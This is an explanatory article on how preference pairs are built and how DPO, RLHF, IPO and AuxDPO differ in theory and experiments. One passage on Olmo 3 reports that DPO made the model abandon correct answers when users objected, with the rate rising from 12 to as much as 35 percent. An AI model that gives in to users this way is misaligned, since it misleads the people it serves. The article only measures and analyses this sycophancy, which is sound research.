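where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities the two models give to an answer. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is the log of how much likelier $C$ is than $R$ to write the answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, identify the same ratio as the reward that best explains such labels. Substituting it into the formula for the best policy gives

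$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With beta at 1, if $C$ gives an answer ten times as often as $R$, DPO multiplies that answer's reference probability by ten before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. The policy shifts toward answers that $C$ gives more often than $R$, and it can end up giving them much more often than $C$ does. A smaller beta makes the shift larger.

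The formula also shows the rule's weakness. DPO learns every difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure this with a classifier based on a single feature of style. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, the classifier can identify the preferred answer 75 percent of the time from bullet points alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce the bias.

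In their experiments, the size rule often failed. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from its original preference data, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. With pairs from just two models, its average score fell by 0.1 points. Using answers from more models improved most of the models they trained, even without a judge. Geng and colleagues had also found that training Tülu to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to a 32-billion-parameter model's made it worse. Pairs made by a rule can thus replace judged pairs in some settings, but the choice of models needs testing each time.

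### How recent open models got their pairs

The Allen Institute for AI used both AI-judged and rule-made pairs for Olmo 3, a family of models released with their training data. Dolci Instruct DPO, the preference dataset for the chat version, has about 260,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues count 125,000 pairs made by the size rule, with Qwen3 32B's reply preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. In those conversations, the stronger model's final reply is also always preferred to the weaker model's.

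The developers' first attempt at the GPT-judged half brought no improvement over their older data. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that they had upgraded both the judge and the models that wrote the answers, and they suspect that nearly all the answers were now good, leaving too little contrast within each pair. They therefore made sure that every set of answers included some from weak models, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 51.9 before preference training to 57.4 with the improved GPT-judged pairs, 57.6 with rule-made pairs, and 60.4 with both.

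The two kinds of pairs also had different side effects. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, DPO raised this rate from 12 to 32 percent. Training on the rule-made pairs alone raised it to 35 percent, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone had less than half the effect of the full dataset. Qwen3 32B gives in to users far more often than Qwen3 0.6B does, and the policy learned this difference along with the useful ones. Reversing the labels lowered the rate to 0.6 percent.

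Apertus 1.5, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in October 2026, reused Dolci's prompts but none of its labels. According to *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the team discarded the original answers and had 24 models write new ones. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored each answer from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team averaged the four scores and paired the best answer with the worst, which gave 245,898 pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model. Both sizes of Apertus also went through online DPO, in which a smaller Qwen model judged answers that Apertus produced during training.

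AI judges can rank more than chat replies. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used one to build DPO training data for OffSeeker, an agent that researches questions on the web. They had a language model score complete records of the agent's searches and reasoning, then paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs.

### Where human judgment remains

No person compared answers to make the pairs for Apertus, but people wrote the rubric, decided to weight its four aspects equally, and later dropped all but helpfulness for the online stage. Such decisions matter when the criteria conflict. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter and notes that principles can legitimately rank answers differently, since one answer may be both more helpful and more harmful than another.

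Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on written principles, makes this human contribution explicit. An AI judge decides which of two answers better follows a principle from a list, and these comparisons are used to train a reward model. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces the principles in Claude's 2023 constitution to sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the AI judge extends the judgment of whoever chose the principles, whether that is the designers or a representative outside body.

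Finding out what people want is still hard when the principles are written down. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and that their answers can depend on the wording. They might respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users".

Human judgments also influence the labels through the judge's own training. OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4, which later rated answers for UltraFeedback. The connection is more direct in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models whose AI labelers received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. Even the size rule depends on earlier evidence that larger models in a family give better answers.

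People also decide which trained model to release. The Olmo 3 team found that limiting the length difference within pairs lowered some benchmark scores but made answers more concise. Staff who read the outputs almost always preferred the shorter ones, and the team chose usability over higher scores.

An AI-labelled dataset therefore still reflects human judgments, but it is harder to say whose. One can ask how well InstructGPT's labelers represent users, but the preferences used to train Apertus come from a rubric, a Qwen model and everything that went into training that model.

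### Rewards without comparisons

Some tasks need no preference labels because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on such tasks, using the result of the check as the reward. The Apertus team ran it on about 349,000 prompts before preference training. For mathematics, the checker compared the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the model's code and gave a reward only if every test passed. Other programs checked whether an answer met the formal constraints in an instruction.

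This departs from RLHF more than DPO does. Each answer gets its own reward, so the method needs no pairs of answers, no judge to choose between them and no Bradley-Terry model. People still contribute many of the problems, reference answers and tests, but these define what counts as correct, not which of two answers someone prefers. The approach works only where correctness can be defined this way. No program can check which summary of the beach-date post is better, and for general chat the Olmo 3 team used a language model as the judge even in its reinforcement-learning stage.

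An automatic check can also supply pairs for DPO. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote solutions to math problems, and a program ranked them by checking their final answers. DPO on these pairs improved a model's reasoning about as much as DPO on pairs made by a rule from the outputs of two much weaker models.

The label source and the training algorithm are therefore separate choices. Ivison and colleagues ran both DPO and PPO on five datasets with human, web or AI labels. The datasets ranked in the same order under both algorithms, with UltraFeedback first and Chatbot Arena last. The gap between those two was 6.3 points with each algorithm, while switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 0.7 points on average.

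## When the two methods reach the same policy and when they do not

When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO and PPO on the same labels, the average scores differed by 0.7 points. The derivation predicts no difference. Unfinished training can explain part of such a gap, but some gaps would remain even with unlimited labels and perfect training, because real networks can't represent every reward or every policy.

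### The conditions for equivalence

Swamy and colleagues' proof that the two methods are equivalent assumes that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward cover the same set of rewards. One version of the proof leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which favors varied answers. The other version includes the reference model.

First, the reward model and DPO arrive at the same reward, because both maximize the likelihood of the same labels over the same set of rewards. Second, reinforcement learning searches for the available policy closest in KL divergence to $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for that reward. DPO's policy is $\pi^*$, because it is exactly optimal for its implicit reward, so reinforcement learning ends at the same policy.

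In the version with a reference model, Swamy and colleagues need the extra condition that the network can represent the best policy, because their definition of the policy's set of rewards leaves out the reference model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the set relative to the reference model, as DPO does. Identical sets are then enough for the two methods to reach the same policy, even if neither network can represent what people want, so the policy they agree on can still be wrong.

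Real language models break each of these conditions to some degree:

- **Exact optimization.** Developers usually stop well before the optimum. Swamy and colleagues' own DPO runs made a single pass through the comparisons at a very low learning rate, and PPO only approximates the best policy for its reward model.
- **Matching sets of rewards.** InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion. Even two copies of one network differ once developers adapt them. An explicit reward model reads the whole answer and returns one number, while the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token.
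- **A representable best policy.** A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't set each answer's probability separately. An update that makes one answer likelier also changes others.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem misspecification is, where no setting of the parameters gives the true reward or the best policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) treats it as the normal case, while Yang and colleagues expect large networks to come close to the required policy. However, the condition Yang and colleagues use covers only the pairs in the dataset, so a network could satisfy it and still be far from that policy on answers that nobody compared.

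### A condition that equivalence does not need

As noted earlier, Yang and colleagues add the condition that the reference model must not override the labels.

The example that illustrated the condition, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for A, B and C, is a counterexample to it. RLHF's final policy there was about 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. DPO has to triple the reference odds of B against A, from 1/7 to 3/7, and keep the odds of C against A at 2/7, which gives the same probabilities. The two policies are identical even though the condition fails, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' proof for the case where both models are adequate.

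Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that the policy has come to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. They also argue that DPO's updates become too weak to make the policy favor it, but with beta at 0.1 the updates weaken only mildly. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by about 22,000 to 1, the weight on the update falls from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time the policy makes the two answers equally likely.

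The proposed alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints that push the policy itself to favor the preferred answer. A developer might well want that, but the constraints change the objective of both methods and don't fix a difference between them.

### Four cases with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues sort the cases by whether each network is flexible enough. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, and judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

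| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO reaches the best policy, and RLHF does as well or worse |
| **Policy model cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either method may do better |

A policy with one adjustable number, $t$, can show how the differences arise. It gives three answers probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference model is the policy at $t=0$, where all three answers are equally likely. Raising $t$ favors the first answer at the expense of the second. Moving $t$ away from zero in either direction makes the third answer less likely.

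**The policy cannot represent the ideal one.** In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, three answers have true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, beta is 1, and the policy's parameter $t$ must stay between −2 and 2. The ideal policy would split its answers between the first two, but no value of $t$ produces that split. RLHF learns the rewards correctly and sets $t$ to one end of its range. At $t=2$, the three answers have probabilities of about 87, 2 and 12 percent, and the penalized reward is 9.9.

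DPO stays at $t=0$, where the penalized reward is only 8, because it fits how often people prefer one answer to another. People split evenly between the first two answers and almost always prefer either to the third. Raising $t$ improves the prediction for the first answer against the third but worsens the predictions for the other two pairs. Lowering $t$ improves the prediction for the second answer against the third and again worsens the other two, so the overall fit is best at $t=0$.

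Both methods fit the policy as closely as possible to $\pi^*$, but they measure closeness differently. RLHF uses the KL divergence, averaged over the policy's own answers. DPO uses the error in predicted preferences, averaged over the pairs people compared. If the policy can match $\pi^*$ exactly, both distances are zero there, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. Otherwise, the closest policy by one measure may not be the closest by the other.

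RLHF's advantage here comes partly from the test, which scores policies by penalized reward, the quantity RLHF's second stage maximizes. Shi and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that both methods start from the goal of maximizing it. A developer who cared more about predicting people's choices could reasonably rank the two policies differently.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training does not always close the gap. Shi and colleagues tried the same example with online DPO and a sampling rule called PILAF. PILAF mixes pairs from the current policy with pairs from two altered versions of it, one farther from the reference model and one closer. The only solution was still $t=0$.

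**The reward model is too weak.** Now suppose the policy can assign any probabilities to the three answers, but the reward model must score the third answer halfway between the other two. The best fit to the same labels gives all three answers the same score. Reinforcement learning then cannot increase the reward, so RLHF returns the reference model. DPO has no such restriction and gives almost all the probability to the first two answers, split evenly.

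Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the weak part if the two networks are the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists, so its probabilities must also reflect how good the possible continuations are. For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $y_{<t}$, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\Big)$$

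If $y_t$ ends the answer, $q^*$ is simply the reward. Otherwise it is a kind of average over everything the reference model might write next:

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. This may be why developers can often use a fairly small reward model with a much larger policy. (Shi and colleagues also find an advantage for reward models when labels are limited, which the next section covers.)

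**Both networks are too weak.** If both networks can represent the same limited set of rewards, RLHF and offline DPO still reach the same policy, and online DPO can beat both. For the same one-number policy, with true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, RLHF and offline DPO settle at about $t=0.76$, where the first and best answer has a probability of 59 percent. Online DPO, with pairs drawn from the current policy, reaches the limit of $t=2$ and gives that answer 87 percent of the time. Comparisons between the second and third answers keep $t$ low, and these become rare as the policy shifts toward the first answer.

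If the sets differ, RLHF can outperform DPO by luck, even with a bad reward model. In another constructed example, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only score the first answer above the second. RLHF follows that mistaken preference, which also makes the third answer rarer. Its penalized reward is 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO, which again stays at the reference model. Shi and colleagues also construct a case where a more flexible reward model leads RLHF to a worse policy than DPO's. These examples rule out any general ranking of the two methods, but they give little evidence about which situation is common in practice.

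### Small tests of the four cases

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the true reward. To represent an adequate reward model, they gave RLHF those scores directly. To represent a weak one, they trained only the last block of the network and a new output layer. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

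The results matched the predictions. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak or when both were. Shi and colleagues attribute the last result to the reward model being the weaker of the two. When both models were adequate, RLHF gained a clear advantage as the researchers scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4. Their theory predicts this, because online DPO's loss can drift further from the penalized reward as the rewards grow.

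These tests are better evidence about online DPO than about the standard method. The DPO runs used fresh answers labeled using the true reward, so DPO had access to that reward even in the runs where RLHF had only a poor approximation of it. The RLHF runs used a more stable regression loss instead of PPO. Freezing half of a network also makes it less flexible, but does not prove that it cannot represent the best policy.

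### How DPO can make a policy worse

In the examples so far, DPO at worst left the policy unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can also lower the expected reward, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

Their example uses the same one-number policy, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for the first, second and third answers. People prefer the second answer to the first and the first to the third. Lowering $t$ would raise the expected reward. But suppose most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People usually choose the first, and this policy can favor the first over the third only by raising $t$, which also makes the second answer less likely.

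The expected reward is

$$\frac{e^t + 2e^{-t}}{e^t + e^{-t} + 1}$$

At $t=0$ the expected reward is 1. If beta is 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO moves $t$ to about 0.5, and the expected reward falls to 0.88. The policy then favors the first answer over the second, although people prefer the second. Moving $t$ to $-0.5$ instead would have raised the expected reward to 1.20.

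RLHF does move that way if its reward model is accurate. The KL penalty stops it at about $t=-0.33$, where the expected reward is 1.13. The reward model in this example can give each answer its own score, so with unlimited data it can match all three preference rates exactly, even if people compared some pairs much more often than others. If labelers had compared the second answer with the others only a few times, its score would be unreliable, and RLHF could go wrong too.

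The general result behind the example is that DPO is a *projection*. It finds the closest reward to the true one, $r^*$, within the set $\mathcal{R}$ of implicit rewards the policy can produce:

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r^*}(y \text{ preferred to } y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,P_{r}(y \text{ preferred to } y'\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times people compared the two answers, and each KL term measures the error in the predicted preference rate for that pair. If the true reward is in the set, every error can be zero and the counts have no effect. Otherwise DPO trades off errors between pairs, giving the most weight to the pairs people compared most often. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, its slope depends on where most of the points are.

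In the example, DPO moves in the right direction if people compare all three pairs equally often. It moves in the wrong direction only if more than about 65 percent of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs. This can happen even when every answer appears in the data. A later section covers the separate problem of missing answers.

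### Adding room for the errors

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives every answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number, $\delta$, which training fits alongside the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Aux}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big) + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_{w,i}\,g_{w,i}+\delta_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}\big)\Big\|^2$$

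Each $g$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability under the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. Without that term, the extra numbers could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. The second term restricts these numbers to parts of the reward that would not affect RLHF's first step away from the reference model.

In the example, the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are the sum of two parts. The first part, −0.5, 0.5 and 0, is a reward that the policy can produce. The second part, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, does not affect which way $t$ should move, because $t$ raises the first answer exactly as much as it lowers the second. AuxDPO fits the policy to the first part and puts the second part into the extra numbers. All the preference rates then match, so how often people compared each pair no longer matters.

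| Training, with beta at 2 | $t$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between first and third | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | −0.21 | 1.08 |
| AuxDPO | −0.25 | 1.09 |
| Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model | −0.33 | 1.13 |

AuxDPO falls a little short of RLHF because its derivation uses an approximation that holds only near the reference model. The approximation is more accurate when beta is larger, because a larger beta keeps the policy closer to that model. Developers often choose a small beta (Swamy and colleagues used 0.05), so it isn't clear how well the theory applies to real training.

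Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy rose from 25.4 percent to 27.1 with DPO and to 39.3 with AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6 percent and AuxDPO 52.0. But they compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so the experiments don't show that AuxDPO reproduces what RLHF would have done with the same labels.

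### When people nearly always agree

All of these comparisons assume the Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) question that assumption in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They argue that two-stage RLHF makes two approximations. It replaces choices between pairs with a score for each answer, and it assumes the reward model can accurately score answers unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids the second, because no reward model scores new answers, but it still relies on the first.

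Both methods assume that scores for individual answers can explain people's preferences between pairs, and this assumption can fail when people disagree. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair appears equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, and both methods leave the reference model unchanged.

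Near-certain preferences cause a different problem. If people prefer one answer with probability $p$, the Bradley-Terry model requires a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. DPO's optimum multiplies the reference odds of the preferred answer by $\big(\frac{p}{1-p}\big)^{1/\beta}$. When everyone agrees, the optimum gives the rejected answer a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty in the original objective no longer keeps the policy close to the reference.

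Many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the preference look like 100 percent even if the next labeler would have disagreed. A flexible enough policy can therefore keep lowering the DPO loss by making the preferred answer ever more probable relative to the other. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues, which found that DPO's implicit rewards tend toward infinity and that even preferred answers often end up with almost no probability.

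An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss, so in theory its scores should grow without bound too. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it usually underfits the labels, which keeps its scores finite and lets the reinforcement-learning stage balance them against the KL penalty. By this account, RLHF stays closer to the reference model partly because its reward model underfits. DPO lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early can restore some of it.

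Azar and colleagues' reply is IPO (identity preference optimization), which gives the gap between the two answers a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

As in the implicit reward, $\rho_\theta$ is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The loss rises again if the gap goes past $1/(2\beta)$. For a pair with mixed labels, the best gap is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, so it depends on the preference rate itself and not on the log-odds. The effect on a single pair with beta at 0.1 is large:

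| Share of people who prefer the answer | Increase in its odds under DPO | Increase in its odds under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 59,000-fold | 12-fold |
| 99% | $9\times10^{19}$-fold | 134-fold |
| 99.9% | $10^{30}$-fold | 147-fold |
| 100% | No limit | 148-fold |

IPO keeps the policy near the reference model by using an objective that is not equivalent to RLHF's. It maximizes the chance that people prefer the policy's answers, minus the KL penalty. Even with perfect training, this generally leads to a different policy from maximizing a Bradley-Terry reward. Whether the result is better seems to depend on the setting. In Gopalan and colleagues' tests on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, IPO ranked preferred answers above rejected ones more accurately than DPO in four of eight settings and less accurately in the other four.

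## What a separate reward model learns from the same labels

Policies trained with an explicit reward model often beat policies trained by offline DPO on the same comparisons, even though the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. The previous section traced some differences to limits on what a network can represent, which remain even with unlimited labels. When labels are limited, another possible reason is that the explicit reward model predicts people's choices between new answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does.

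### Two ways to score an answer

One language model can provide both kinds of reward. As the network reads a prompt and an answer, it converts the text into a long list of numbers, the *hidden representation*, which captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model takes the representation $h(x,y)$ of the finished answer and multiplies it by a list of fitted weights $u$. The implicit reward adds up a term for each token instead:

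$$r(x,y) = u\cdot h(x,y), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t} a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the token $y_t$ to the reference model's, given the text before it.

For the best policy, the formula for $q^*$ in the previous section gives the value of each term after the first:

$$\beta\, a_t = q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - q^*(y_{t-1}\mid x,y_{<t-1})$$

Each token's term in the implicit reward is the amount by which that token changes the answer's prospects. To get every term right, a policy has to track how promising each partial answer is. Swamy and colleagues therefore argue that the implicit reward is more like a Q-function than a reward. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of a choice, including everything likely to follow it.

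In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others. A policy has to learn which way to turn at every point, so it needs labels that determine all of those turns.

### A steady gap on Reddit summaries

In the summarization experiment described earlier, online DPO beat offline DPO without new human labels. Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out the usual explanations for such a gap. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained both policies with the same DPO loss, settings and number of updates. Only the training pairs differed, with the offline policy using human-labelled summaries and the online policy using fresh summaries ranked by the reward model.

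With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers repeated the comparison with progressively smaller fractions of the human labels, and a second pass of offline DPO did not close it. The result did not depend on using GPT-4o as the judge, because the online policy also did better on a direct measure of how well it fitted the data while staying near the reference model.

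The explicit reward model also predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did. To test whether the reference model caused the gap, the researchers fitted a third reward, which adds up the policy's token log-probabilities without subtracting the reference model's. It predicted choices better than DPO's implicit reward but worse than the explicit model. The three rewards ranked in the same order when they were used to pick the best of many newly sampled summaries. So scoring token by token lowered accuracy, and including the reference model lowered it further.

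### Explanations that do not account for the gap

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations from earlier research, including that two-stage methods keep the policy closer to the reference model. But both policies they compared had the same kind of penalty, and other researchers had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it.

Another explanation is that extra examples make the best policy easier to find, even if they add no information. A Sudoku with more squares filled in is easier to solve, although the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO and used the reward model to label the additional summaries. The win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the explanation, although the first batch of fresh summaries may already have provided most of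 the benefit.

A third possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The Reddit comparisons include summaries from many sources, so the researchers built a narrower dataset, with pairs sampled only from the fine-tuned policy and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced, but online DPO starting from the fine-tuned policy now only matched offline DPO. Ranking new samples with a reward model thus gave no advantage in the first round when the original pairs already came from the policy in training. This suggests that some of the gain in the main experiment probably came from the fresh summaries.

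Swamy and colleagues doubt that sampling fresh answers has value in itself, because with enough computing power one could calculate the best policy for the reward model without sampling. But computing power is limited in real training, so sampling may still help.

Earlier studies had found that explicit reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers than DPO's implicit reward does. The experiments show the same result, but they don't explain why one reward should generalize better when both start from the same network and the same labels.

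### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that, for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than writing a good one. Computer scientists call this a *generation-verification gap*. The reward behind people's choices may be a fairly simple function, and neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions. The best policy for that reward can be much more complicated.

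On this account, fitting a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO must search all the policies the network can represent. The paper proves that two-stage RLHF finds the policy in the smaller set that best fits the labels, provided the network can represent the policies involved. It identifies no practical way to confine DPO to that set without first fitting a reward model.

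A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of many summaries as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better, as one would expect if judging summaries is easy. But Ivison and colleagues got a gain in grade-school math from a larger reward model, so the pattern may not extend to tasks where judging is harder.

The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging and writing are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

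- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, a policy has almost nothing to plan, so writing becomes nearly as simple as judging. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, labelled them and judged the results. Adding a round of online DPO to the offline policy raised its win rate by about one point at most.
- **ROUGE-L.** This metric measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A perfect judge would need to know the human summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. When ROUGE-L supplied the labels and the final scores, online DPO brought no improvement.

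Both results fit the prediction, but neither test used human labels, and each result has another possible explanation. In the two-word summary test, the offline policy may have had little left to gain because its summaries were already close to the best possible. The ROUGE-L policy could still improve, since a second pass of offline DPO raised its score slightly. But the reward model in that test may have ranked answers badly because it could not work out what the human summary contained, however easy or hard the answers were to write.

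The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close with enough comparisons, because the labels would eventually determine the policy everywhere. The experiments show no sign of this. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the Reddit dataset is much too small for the gap to close. That is plausible, but it means this part of their account is not yet confirmed by the data.

### A judge that cannot write

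In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit rewards usually rank new answers less accurately than separate reward models do, but they reject the explanation that this is because generating right answers is harder than recognizing them. They prove that an implicit reward can score right answers above wrong ones even if its policy almost never produces a right one.

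Suppose the implicit reward must score every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt. The theorem constructs a policy that achieves this while satisfying

$$\pi(C(x)\mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x)\mid x)$$

The implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become, so it can be accurate even when correct answers are still rare. With $\delta$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, correct answers need to become at most about 22,000 times more likely. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy whose implicit reward is perfectly accurate may still produce one only once in 45 million.

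To test this, the researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be much harder in general. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B on pairs of routes, only one of which was a valid cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3 percent of the time, and the explicit reward model did so 98.0 percent of the time. Yet the policy used to compute the implicit reward generated no correct cycles, even for networks it had trained on.

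### How wording misleads the implicit reward

Razin and colleagues propose instead that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular words in an answer. In a separate experiment, they wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement. Across four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit reward models still scored 100 percent, while the implicit rewards scored about 2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the implicit rewards ranked the paraphrases almost exactly backwards.

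The difference comes from how one training pair changes the score of another answer. Suppose that training adjusts only the last layer of the network, which leaves the hidden representations fixed. For an explicit reward model, an update on the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ changes the score of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)$$

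Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability the reward model assigned to the labeler making the opposite choice. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. Since representations capture meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually gains too, even if the two share no words.

The change in the implicit reward also depends on similarities between representations, but it compares the two answers token by token. It multiplies each similarity by a coefficient. For the token $\bar y_k$ in the new answer and the token $v_l$ in a training answer $v$, the coefficient is

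$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{s}\pi(s\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(s\mid x,v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Matching tokens always give a positive coefficient. If the tokens differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms, the coefficient can be negative, in which case raising one word's probability lowers the other's.

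The simplest case of the problem involves one-word answers. Suppose the reference model answers "Yes" and "No" 30 percent of the time each, and "Sure" and "Nope" 20 percent each. Training on pairs that prefer "Yes" to "No" triples the weight of "Yes" and cuts the weight of "No" to a third, without directly changing the other two. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 64 percent for "Yes", 7 for "No", and 14 each for "Sure" and "Nope". "Sure" and "Nope" are still equally likely, so the policy has not learned which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, as long as the representations stay fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on one-token answers missing from the training data remains at 50 percent however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank "Sure" and "Nope" correctly if the representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes".

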